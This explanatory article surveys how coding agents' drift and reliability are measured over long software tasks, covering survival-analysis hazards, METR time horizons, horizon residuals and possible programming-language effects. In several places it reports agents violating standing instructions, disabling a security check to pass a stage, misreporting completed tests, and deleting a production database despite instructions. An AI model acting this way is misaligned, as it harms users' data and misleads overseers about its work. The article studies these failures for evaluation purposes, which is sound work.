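# Measuring how reliably and safely coding agents work through long software tasks, and comparing their drift rate across programming languages

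## Coding agents, long tasks and the meanings of drift

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and repairs software with little human supervision. Coding agents grew out of programs that suggested the rest of a line and, later, language models that could write a whole function from a description. An agent can also open the files of an existing project, change them, run the project's tests and try again when they fail. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) that five leading agents opened in six months across more than 61,000 projects.

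Much of the work that people want to give coding agents requires dozens of changes, each building on earlier ones. Agents often start these tasks well but later depart from what their users asked for. How soon they do so may depend on the programming language, its tools and the checks the agent can run. Measuring this requires careful definitions of an agent, a task and a departure.

### One run, step by step

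Suppose a developer maintains a small web service for booking meeting rooms, and one of its tests has begun to fail. The developer names the test and asks an agent for a fix. The software around the language model sends it the request, some general instructions and a list of available tools. The model proposes running the failing test. This proposal is only text until the software accepts it and carries it out, as *From Prompt to Harness* (2026) explains for file edits. The software runs the test and returns the output. The model then proposes reading two files. The code in them compares times from different time zones, so the model proposes an edit, a rebuild and another test. If the edit has broken something else, the cycle repeats. The run ends when the model marks the work as finished or a limit on time or money is reached.

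The model retains nothing between these exchanges, so each call has to include whatever the model needs from earlier ones. Ben Sghaier and colleagues describe an agent that resends the entire history every time. This works until the history outgrows the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) points out that old commands, whole files and long test logs all take up that space. On a long task, the agent eventually has to leave out some of the history, which may include a requirement from the first hour.

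The model is the trained language model alone. The harness is the software around it that supplies tools, manages context and runs commands. An agent is the model and harness together, a definition that *Harness Engineering* (2026) traces to a series of engineering posts from early 2026. Researchers still disagree about where a harness begins and ends, according to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026). *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) offers one workable test, which checks for a loop, tools, context management and some control over what the agent may do.

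The project adds two more parts, a toolchain and a set of checks. A language's toolchain is its compiler or interpreter, build system, package manager and libraries. The checks are anything that can alert the agent to a problem while it works: compiler errors, type checkers, linters (programs that flag suspicious code) and any tests the agent can see. A compiler belongs to the toolchain, but its error messages are checks. This overlap makes languages hard to compare, because an agent that moves from Python to Rust gets a new toolchain and new checks at the same time.

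A change to the harness can make an agent worse, though users tend to blame the model. Ben Sghaier and colleagues kept one model fixed and tested it with 35 successive releases of a single harness. Later releases used nearly twice as much text without solving significantly more tasks. Harnesses can also update automatically. A score therefore applies to one version of a model in one version of a harness, and a report that names only the model doesn't fully identify what the researchers tested.

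### Why short tests say little about long tasks

The usual test of a coding agent is to give it a project and one reported problem, then check whether the right tests pass. The score is the share of problems solved. An agent with a high score can still be unlikely to finish a long task without a failure. If it succeeded at 95% of changes, independently each time, it would get through fifty in a row only about 8% of the time. At 98%, it would do so about 36% of the time, so a three-point gap on short problems becomes a more than fourfold difference on the long task.

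Even that calculation assumes too much, because it treats each change as independent. In a short test, every problem starts from code that other people wrote. In a long task, the agent's thirtieth change builds on its previous twenty-nine. Suppose it chose a poor way to store booking times at change four. Nothing fails until change twenty-two introduces weekly bookings, and by then a lot of code depends on that choice. An agent may also find and repair an earlier mistake, or work better because it knows the project. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes evidence that failures cluster at particular points in a run and that some runs show signs of trouble before they fail. Neither pattern fits a series of independent coin tosses, so a forecast from short tests could underestimate or overestimate the agent's reliability on long tasks.

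Long tasks also require skills that a single bug fix barely tests. For example, *ForgeTrain* (2026) notes that an agent working across context windows has to recover the state of the project, work out what remains unfinished and preserve its progress. Testers can divide a long task into separately verifiable stages, such as one change request or one bug fix, to see where a run went wrong as well as whether it did.

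### What agents can do in late 2026

The best agents now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person days. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long people need for the same work. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Progress is weaker where no program can check the answer. METR's staff had models design evaluations for them and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows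 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Figures from everyday work are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents, unaided, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The rate was 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tried on the research group Epoch AI's own tasks met the group's standard for an employee. Most controlled studies of long coding tasks used models from the first half of 2026, so their absolute scores are already dated, but the contrasts within each study should hold up better.

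### Four things called drift

Researchers use the word "drift" for several different problems. To distinguish them, suppose the developer of the booking service gives an agent twelve change requests to complete in order, along with a file of standing instructions. One instruction forbids writing customers' e-mail addresses to the logs.

Under request three, cancelling a booking must free the room, and the agent implements this correctly. At request seven it adds weekly bookings, and from then on a room stays blocked after its booking is cancelled. This is loss of correctness, because the service no longer does what the specification requires. Testers usually detect it with hidden tests, which the agent cannot see and so cannot tailor its work to.

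Decay of code quality is harder to spot from outside. Several requests involve checking a date, and each time the agent pastes in the same fifteen lines instead of writing one shared function. Every test passes and users notice nothing. Request ten then changes the rules for valid dates, so the agent has to edit five copies. If it misses one, the service makes errors that users see. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself includes software quality among its agents' weaknesses.

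At request nine, while looking for a bug, the agent decides to log every incoming message in full, including e-mail addresses. It finds the bug and the new feature works, but it has departed from a standing instruction, and no test of the booking features would reveal this. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) studies this kind of departure, using instructions that compete with values such as privacy and security. Good results on short tests are weak evidence that an agent will avoid it. Most of the models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) did extremely well on single exchanges, but many were vulnerable to drift once pressure had built up in their context.

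Finally, the agent reports that all twelve requests are complete and the full test suite passes, but it last ran the suite at request eight. Its report does not match the work done, even if requests nine to twelve happen to work. The agent need not have intended to deceive, since an early test result may have stayed in the context after it stopped being current. Such reports can distort measurements. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) criticizes most evaluations for accepting an agent's "done" without checking it, and Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a model that submitted work on every trial while an outside check accepted 44% of it.

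Other papers define drift by its cause instead of its outcome. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses "state drift" for cases where the current facts are in the context but the agent acts on an older version of them. For example, an agent might rename a database field at request five and use the old name at request eleven. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* distinguishes "commitment drift", in which the original intention is missing from later contexts. Either could explain the outcomes above, and a tester who sees only that cancellation has stopped working cannot tell which occurred. The difference matters for the repair, because better retrieval of old information helps only if that information was missing. Neither kind of drift changes the model's trained weights, as *Agent Drift* (2026) stresses; only the text the model receives changes. "Persona drift",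 the subject of *ContextEcho* (2026), is a shift in the assistant's manner over a long session. It need not affect the software, so it is not discussed further here.

From here on, "drift rate" refers only to loss of correctness and means the probability that a run that has been correct so far fails the next stage. The other problems need their own measures. For code quality, these might be the amount of duplicated code or the effort that later changes take. For instructions, a tester can count violations against the number of occasions on which the instruction applied. For reports, the tester can compare the agent's statements with the record of commands it ran. A single combined score would be misleading, because an agent can improve one figure at the expense of another. For example, an agent that gets a stage to pass by switching off a security check that its instructions protect lowers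 its drift rate but breaks an instruction.

### Capability, reliability and safety

An agent is capable of a task if it can ever succeed at it, and reliable if it succeeds every time. Its safety depends on what harm it causes when it fails or takes shortcuts.

An average success rate doesn't separate capability from reliability. Suppose two agents both score 80% on ten tasks. The first always solves the same eight and never the other two, while the second solves each of the ten four times out of five. A team could use the first agent by keeping the two kinds of task it fails for people, but it would have to check everything the second one did. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast and explains two measures that show it. The measure pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k requires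 all k to succeed. With five attempts per task, the first agent scores 80% on both measures, and the second scores almost 100% on pass@5 and about 33% on pass^5.

A long task resembles the stricter measure because one unrepaired failure can spoil the whole task. Rabanser and colleagues found that, across 14 models, recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

Success rates also don't measure how severe a failure is. Rabanser and colleagues recount that in July 2025 a coding assistant from Replit deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions forbidding such changes. A table of success rates would count that as one failure, the same as a badly formatted answer. Severity depends largely on whether anyone can reverse the action. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, describes a scale of risk from read-only queries to irreversible steps such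 as deployments and payments, and argues for stronger verification as the stakes rise.

Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as one dimension of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and predictability. For coding agents, there is a case for treating safety separately, because an agent can cause harm while still completing its task. The agent that logged e-mail addresses, for example, completed its stage. A drift rate measures reliability, so two agents with the same rate could pose very different dangers.

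### Why the programming language might matter

A language effect is the difference in an outcome that results from changing only the programming language and what necessarily comes with it. Such an effect has at least five plausible sources. These are hypotheses to be tested, and for most of them it is easy to think of a reason why the effect might be the opposite.

- Amount of training data. Models learn from existing code, and far more public code exists in Python or JavaScript than in, say, OCaml. More examples should mean fewer mistakes per stage. But a large body of code also contains a lot of outdated and careless work for a model to reproduce.

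- Strictness of the compiler. If the agent renames a field in the booking service, a strict compiler rejects the program and points to the places that still use the old name. In plain Python the mistake may surface only when the faulty line runs, perhaps several stages later. Strictness has a price, since the agent spends effort satisfying the compiler, and a program that compiles can still leave a cancelled room blocked.

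- Speed of builds. An agent with a fixed budget of time can try more repairs if each attempt takes two seconds instead of five minutes. Slow builds may also lead it to test less often. Jarmak describes large organisations where builds and tests are too slow to run in full on every change, though without comparing languages on this point.

- Quality of error messages. The message goes straight into the model's context, so a short one that names the faulty line should help more than two hundred lines of compiler output. Long messages also use up space that the agent needs for other things. How much this matters to a model that has seen thousands of similar messages in training is unclear.

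- Maturity of libraries. Where a well-tested library handles logins, the agent can call it. Otherwise it has to write that code itself, with more chances to get it wrong. A popular library that changes often brings its own problem, because the model may have learned an older version.

Switching languages changes several of these properties at once. Python has abundant training data and mature libraries, needs no lengthy compilation and checks little before a program runs. Rust has a strict compiler with detailed error messages, slower builds and less public code. If agents drifted less in one than in the other, we could not tell from that result alone which property was responsible, and two strong effects could cancel out and leave no visible difference. A tester can vary some of these properties within a single language, for example by running the same Python task with and without a type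 checker while keeping everything else the same.

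## The mathematics of failing over many stages

Strict compilers, slow builds and scarce training data can affect an agent's correctness only by changing its chance of failing some stage. The drift rate at stage t, written h(t), is the chance that an agent fails that stage given that it passed every earlier stage. Statisticians call this the hazard in survival analysis, the study of how long things last. A run that broke the booking service at request 3 doesn't count toward h(9), whatever happens at request 9.

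A run completes n stages without a failure only if it passes each of them in turn. The probability of this is its survival:

S(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

The formula holds even when stages depend on one another, because each factor is already conditional on success so far. The assumptions come in when someone replaces the separate hazards with a single number. Suppose every stage has the same hazard h, and let p = 1 − h. Then S(n) = p^n. To find how long a task can be before success falls to some level s, set p^n = s and take logarithms of both sides:

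n = log(s) / log(p)

If an agent completes each stage with probability p = 0.98, half of all runs have failed after about 34 stages. At p = 0.96, half have failed after about 17, so doubling the failure rate per stage roughly halves the length of task an agent can manage. That length also falls quickly as the required success rate rises. At p = 0.98, 80% of runs complete 11 stages and 90% complete five, but fewer than 99% complete even one.

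A failure is permanent in this calculation. An agent that breaks something at stage 4 and repairs it at stage 6 still counts as having failed, so S(n) can be lower than the share of runs that end with working software.

### Counting the runs that never failed

Suppose ten runs attempt the twelve change requests for the booking service. Four runs fail, at requests 3, 5, 8 and 12, and stop there. The other six pass all twelve. If the hazard is roughly constant, its best estimate is the number of failures divided by the number of stages attempted. The failed runs attempted 3 + 5 + 8 + 12 = 28 stages and the others 72, so the estimate is 4/100, or 4% per stage.

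The six successful runs are censored, meaning that the test ended before they failed, though they presumably would have failed eventually. Leaving them out because they have no failure point would give 4/28, or 14%. This error always makes the agent look worse, because the omitted runs are the ones that went best. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) likewise warns that discarding censored subjects from medical data introduces significant bias. The usual remedy, which *SurvICL* (2026) describes for models that divide time into intervals, is to include the intervals before a case was censored and count them as free of failure.

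Leaving out runs that never fail can greatly inflate the estimated failure rate. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten models on 280 chains of 20 requests each. In the first attempts, 1,645 runs failed at least once and 1,079 passed every request cleanly. Claude Opus 5.5 had 156 clean runs. Its failure rate was about 2.8% per request, counting only requests reached by runs that had not yet failed. Excluding the 156 clean runs would raise that estimate to roughly 10%.

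An average of turns passed has a related problem. If no run had reached the cap, an average of m stages passed would mean one failure for every m + 1 stages attempted, a hazard of 1/(m + 1). In the ten-run example, the average of 9.6 would give a hazard of 9.4%, more than double the correct figure, because the cap cut six of the runs short. A cap also makes differences between agents look smaller. Two agents with hazards of 4% and 2% would pass 24 and 49 stages on average if they could continue until they failed, but over twelve stages they would average 9.3 and 10.5.

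The shortcut is safe when every run fails well before the cap. *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best result without retries was an average of 6.2 turns passed, out of a possible 101. Each run ended at its first failure, so the agent attempted an average of 7.2 turns per failure, which implies h of about 1/7.2, or 0.14. The standard error was 0.7, too small for any of the 20 runs to have reached the cap.

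A capped average is still a valid statistic if the cap is stated. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports it as the restricted mean survival time, which is the area under the survival curve up to the cap. It can be used to rank agents or compare tests only when the cap is the same.

If the hazard changes along the task, the tester can estimate it at each stage by dividing the failures there by the number of runs that arrived still correct. The pass rate at each stage is one minus this hazard, and multiplying the pass rates gives the Kaplan–Meier curve, the standard estimate of survival. For the ten runs, this is 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 = 60%, which matches the six out of ten that finished. The constant-hazard estimate, 0.96^12, is 61%.

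All of this assumes that the reason a run ended early was unrelated to how it was going. Stopping after a fixed number of stages meets that condition, but a limit on time or money may not, since a struggling agent is more likely to exhaust its budget. Treating such a run as censored would then overstate the agent's reliability. Cuadron and Gupta count chains that ran out of budget as failures. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) suggests giving each kind of ending its own hazard, so that several compete at every step. Statistical methods for this already exist, but evaluations seldom record the outcome of each attempt in enough detail to use them.

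### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant hazard explains why agents succeed less often on longer tasks. He used METR's 170 tasks and measured their length by the minutes a person would need, so the hazard is a chance of failure per human-minute instead of per stage. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

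If the proposal is right, the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be log(0.8)/log(0.5), or about a third, of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For 90% the fraction is about a seventh, for 99% a seventieth and for 99.9% a seven-hundredth. Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own two-parameter log-logistic curve. Ord suggested that this is because long tasks consist of many subtasks, any one of which can make the whole task fail, and agents aren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

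METR's measurements fit a constant hazard less well. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, where a constant hazard predicts about three times. Human success rates also fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but their success rate there was still above 20%.

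A constant hazard means that an agent's chance of failing at the next stage doesn't depend on how many it has completed. That would be odd for software development, where each stage leaves code behind for the next. If the hazard falls, the early stages are the riskiest, perhaps because the agent has to choose a design before it knows the project. A run that gets through them is then less likely to fail at its next stage than a new run is at its first. If the hazard rises, as it would if mistakes or tangled code piled up, later stages are riskier, and tests of only the first few overestimate how reliable the agent will be in the rest.

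By February 2026 Ord had changed position. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted a reanalysis that had fitted a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k), to METR's data. λ sets the time scale, and k determines whether the hazard falls (k < 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k > 1) over time. The fitted k was below 1 for every AI model, around 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for people. But a log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, and the two give very different estimates at high reliability. The Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's, and Ord concluded that nobody knows which is right.

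### How a mixture makes the hazard seem to fall

A pooled hazard can fall even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a hazard of 2% at every stage, and half are hard, with a hazard of 20%. At the first stage the pooled hazard is 11%. After ten stages about 82% of the runs on easy tasks survive but only 11% of those on hard tasks, so nearly nine in ten of the remaining runs are on easy tasks. The pooled hazard is then about 4% at stage 11 and close to 2% by stage 21. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original proposal.

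A curve of success against task length compares different tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that no log-logistic or Weibull curve of this kind, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task. A fitted k of 0.6 shows only that the shape parameter within tasks is at least 0.6.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes as a task goes on. Suppose each task has a constant hazard and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Then the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds, because the total risk is the same. If the hazard falls within tasks, the long run should succeed more often, because its second hour is less risky than the first hour of a second short run. Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual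 runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five leading models in METR's older data set, comparisons between runs launched at different times suggested that the hazard rises on average.

That second result is fragile. In the newer data set it held for nine of ten leading models in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour. METR never observed the same task at two lengths, so this can't be tested with its data. Difficulty may grow faster than the time people need.

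Tests that grade every stage don't need that last assumption, because they follow each run from one stage to the next. Cuadron and Gupta divided their chains into quarters and found that, for every model, the hazard in the last quarter was at least as high as in the first. It rose only from 5.1% to 5.4% for Kimi K3 but doubled from 3.3% to 6.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Even so, a single constant rate overestimated the share of entirely clean chains by only 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points, so p^n is a good approximation for chains of 20 Python requests.

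These chains varied greatly in difficulty. All ten models completed 46 of them at the first attempt and none completed another 44, whereas independent failures would predict fewer than one of each. The pooled hazard should therefore have fallen as the hard chains dropped out, but it did not. Something probably offset the decline, such as harder requests later on or the growing body of the agent's own code. The hazard may also have risen during the runs behind the 6.2-turn average. A constant hazard of 0.14 would give 20 runs a standard error of about 1.5, twice what Sobal and colleagues report, so the runs failed at more similar turns than a constant hazard would produce.

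### Predicting a long task from its stages

Knowing h(t) exactly wouldn't explain why stages fail. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, distinguish three reasons why agents do worse on longer tasks. The first is compounding, since more stages give more chances to fail even if each is no harder than a stage in a short task. The second is harder local work, since a long task may contain stages that are more ambiguous or specialized, or have weaker tests, and would be difficult wherever they appeared. The third is history dependence, in which earlier execution makes later work harder by leaving a long transcript, altered code or uncorrected errors.

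Compounding, harder local work and history dependence each require a different control. To account for compounding, a tester measures the stages separately and combines the results. To account for harder local work, the tester matches the difficulty of individual stages between short and long tasks. To account for history dependence, the tester runs the same work with its history kept, cleared, compressed or repaired.

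Peng and colleagues propose starting from a prediction. Divide the task into stages, each with its own acceptance test, and run the same agent on each stage from a checkpoint at which all earlier stages are complete. Let q_i be its success rate at stage i. If every stage is required and the checkpoints fit together into one path, the predicted success on the whole task is the product baseline:

P_expected = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n

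Then let the agent attempt the task from start to finish and call its success rate P_observed. The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of the ratio:

Γ = log(P_expected / P_observed)

In their example, an agent has four independent repairs to make and completes each one 80% of the time when tested separately. Its predicted chance of completing all four is 0.8^4, or about 0.41. If it completes all four in 41% of full runs, compounding is enough to account for its failures. If it does so in only 10%, it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted, and the residual is log(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

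A residual near zero means that the predicted and observed success rates agree within the precision of the data. The residual can also be negative if the agent benefits from knowing the project or repairs its own earlier mistakes. When both success rates are very low, the comparison provides little information.

The residual connects directly to the drift rate. In a full run graded at the same stages, the chance of passing stage i after passing all the earlier ones is 1 − h(i). The residual is therefore a sum with one term per stage:

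Γ = log(q_1 / (1 − h(1))) + … + log(q_n / (1 − h(n)))

Suppose the terms for the four repairs are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The third repair has the largest term. There, the agent passes 80% of the time from a clean checkpoint but only about 44% of the time in a full run. This repair is the first place to investigate, though the problem may have started earlier.

The predicted success rate has to be calculated for each task before averaging across tasks. If an agent always passes both stages of one task and passes each stage of another half the time, the predictions are 100% and 25%, which average 62.5%. Multiplying the average stage rate of 75% by itself gives 56%, which is the wrong baseline. When agents can retry, recover or take different routes, multiplying stage rates no longer works, and Peng and colleagues recommend simulating the possible transitions between checkpoints instead.

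### How uncertain a residual is

For independent runs, Peng and colleagues give an approximate variance. If stage i has m_i separate trials and there are m_0 full runs, then

Var(Γ) ≈ Σ (1 − q_i) / (m_i q_i) + (1 − P_observed) / (m_0 P_observed)

In the four-repair example, with 50 trials of each repair and 50 full runs, the separate trials contribute 0.02 to the variance and the full runs contribute 0.18. The standard error is about 0.45, so a 95% interval for the logarithm runs from roughly 0.5 to 2.3. This means the agent succeeds between about 1.7 and 10 times less often than predicted. Most of that uncertainty comes from the full runs, because only about five of the 50 succeed. If none did, the logarithm would have no finite value.

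The formula is better suited to planning than to reporting. It assumes that trials are independent, but they often share tasks, checkpoints or random seeds. Peng and colleagues expect this to make the formula understate the variance, and they recommend calculating the interval by resampling whole tasks. The example suggests that a few dozen runs per language will be enough to establish only large differences between two languages.

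### What the checkpoints decide

The residual depends on what the agent receives at each checkpoint. It might start in a fresh conversation or with a long transcript from earlier stages. Evaluators might repair the agent's own code or, as in the benchmark ChainSWE, replace its earlier changes with verified ones. A fresh conversation with reference code removes every effect of history from the prediction, while a retained transcript keeps the difficulty of working with a long context in the prediction, so the residual excludes it.

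A checkpoint can also give the agent information that it would have to work out for itself in a full run. For example, the instruction "now update the booking interface" reveals what to change next. Separate stages may also receive more total time and retries than a full run. Either difference produces a positive residual even if history does no harm, so Peng and colleagues want testers to match budgets where they can, report the costs and fix the checkpoints in advance.

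Sometimes the reference checkpoint doesn't fit the agent's earlier work. An agent might store a weekly booking as one repeating rule, while the reference solution stores a separate entry for every week. Both are valid, but starting the next stage from the reference code tests a situation that the agent's own run would never reach. Similarly, the separate and continuous scores of the benchmark SWE-Milestone don't amount to a residual, because they still have to be combined along the path of dependent stages.

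Task length needs two measures. Work exposure is the number of required stages that a tester can verify separately. Dependency depth is the number of stages in the longest chain where each stage builds on the one before. A hundred unrelated renamings have high exposure and almost no depth. Changing a database's structure, then the storage code, then the interface and then the program that uses it is only four stages, but all four are in one chain. The number of turns an agent takes measures neither, since one command can edit hundreds of files and one obscure bug can take many turns to fix.

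Peng and colleagues suggest varying depth while holding local difficulty roughly constant. If the residual is larger for deep tasks than for shallow ones with the same exposure, dependence between stages becomes a more likely explanation than the amount of work. Both measures depend on how the task is divided, so the comparison should be repeated with other reasonable divisions. If the residual changes sign from one division to another, no firm conclusion is possible.

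### What a residual cannot explain

A positive residual means that full runs do worse than the chosen prediction. The cause could be a distracting transcript, damaged code, poor planning or a failure to recover, and finding out which requires changing one of these while holding the others fixed. Correlations are weaker evidence. For example, Peng and colleagues cite a test in which none of the 71 runs that compressed their context midway succeeded, against 8.9% of the others. Compression may have destroyed something the agent needed, or the runs that needed compression may already have been in trouble.

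Faulty grading can also create or hide a residual. The position paper cites an audit in which judges disagreed with purpose-written tests in 1.4% of cases and with tests inherited from existing projects in 32.4%. Errors at the higher rate could obscure a modest effect. The paper does not measure a residual itself, and none of the nine studies it reviews carried out the full procedure, so the method, though well specified, is largely untried.

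### Two ways for a language to cause failures

A language can raise each stage's ordinary failure rate, the residual, or both. Suppose an agent attempts equivalent ten-stage tasks in three imaginary languages and completes 35% of the tasks in each language.

| Language | Success per stage, tested separately | Predicted for ten stages | Observed | Horizon residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 35% | 35% | 0 |
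| B | 98% | 82% | 35% | 0.85 |
| C | 94% | 54% | 35% | 0.43 |

The three languages would tie in a ranking by final score. In language A, the agent makes frequent ordinary mistakes, and anything that helped it with single changes, such as clearer error messages or more training examples, would help with the whole task. In language B, it handles single changes almost perfectly but does much worse when it has to continue from its own work, so the cause is probably something that builds up between stages. In language C, the agent has some of both problems.

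A single language feature might also have opposing effects. A strict compiler could lower success at each stage by using up the agent's budget, but also catch mistakes that would otherwise stay hidden until much later. The final score might barely change. To see both effects, a tester would have to run the full task in every language and also run each stage separately, starting from reference states that are equally good in each language.

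## How far agents get before failing

Most studies of long tasks make the work longer and record where agents go wrong, rather than testing each stage separately. METR measures length by the hours a person would need, while other groups count change requests, checkpoints in a growing specification, or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). These units can't be converted into one another, and the same model can look strong on one measure and weak on another.

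### Human hours

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how far agents get before failing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, in terms of how long people take, at which an agent has a given probability of success, estimated from a fitted curve. It reflects task difficulty and has little to do with how long the agent runs, since agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

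The tasks come from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and from 66 shorter ones that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and precisely specified, and a program can score the result. For most tasks, METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to work as fast as they can with roughly the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people succeed in one hour and four hours, it is two hours. These people are new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone familiar with the code would probably need less time.

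An agent gets six independent runs at each task, with limits on time and tokens. METR then fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time. With t for the human time and H for the 50% horizon, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

The chance of success is one half when task length t equals H. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is H divided by 4^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the end of 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That makes β about 0.58. If the hazard were constant, the 80% horizon would be about an hour and a half. On the same fitted curve, the 99% horizon is about seven seconds, which is hard to believe. METR publishes no 99% figure, because measuring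 one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every task of that length. Much of the apparent randomness comes from differences between tasks, and the same kind of mixture can make a pooled hazard seem to fall.

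METR also wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, since many people could work on them at once. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair uncovers another problem, so it has dependency depth as well as work exposure. But the curve uses only success or failure on the whole task, so it can't show at which repair the agent went wrong.

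### A shortage of long tasks

A model's time horizon depends on the tasks used to estimate it. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks for Time Horizon 1.1, its estimates for the same 14 models changed.

| Model | 50% horizon in minutes, original suite | 50% horizon in minutes, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
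| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

The figures in brackets are confidence intervals. METR attributes most of the shift in estimates to the new mix of tasks and to chance, and a small part to a change in the software that runs the tests. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, progress since 2023 looked faster, with horizons doubling every 131 days instead of every 165.

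Estimates of an agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, are least certain for the best models because the test suite has too few tasks that they fail. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice that the suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

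The November update by Kinniment and colleagues adds tasks that should take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America. The press has reported a horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra. That is well beyond what the older suite could measure, so the figure presumably relies on the added tasks. The lengths of these tasks are estimates, which matters because the whole scale is based on how long tasks take people.

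### Why hours cannot rank languages

METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) includes the uncertainty in those times. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

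Tasks do not get harder for AI at a steady rate as they take humans longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming a steady rate. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Success also varied with the kind of work on internal research tasks at OpenAI, where agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 35% of the time at launching them.

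These weaknesses make time horizons unsuitable for comparing languages. METR doesn't repeat each task in several languages, so splitting its results by language would compare different pieces of work. Even if the tasks were repeated, measuring them in human hours would distort the comparison. Suppose a Python programmer needs one hour to add a search page to the booking service and a Rust programmer needs two. If an agent succeeds half the time in both languages, its horizon is one hour in Python and two in Rust, so it would look twice as capable in Rust despite succeeding equally often. Different people would also be timed in each language, and a difference in their speed alone could produce a large gap. Comparing success rates on the same task in both languages is simpler and needs no human times.

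### Change requests

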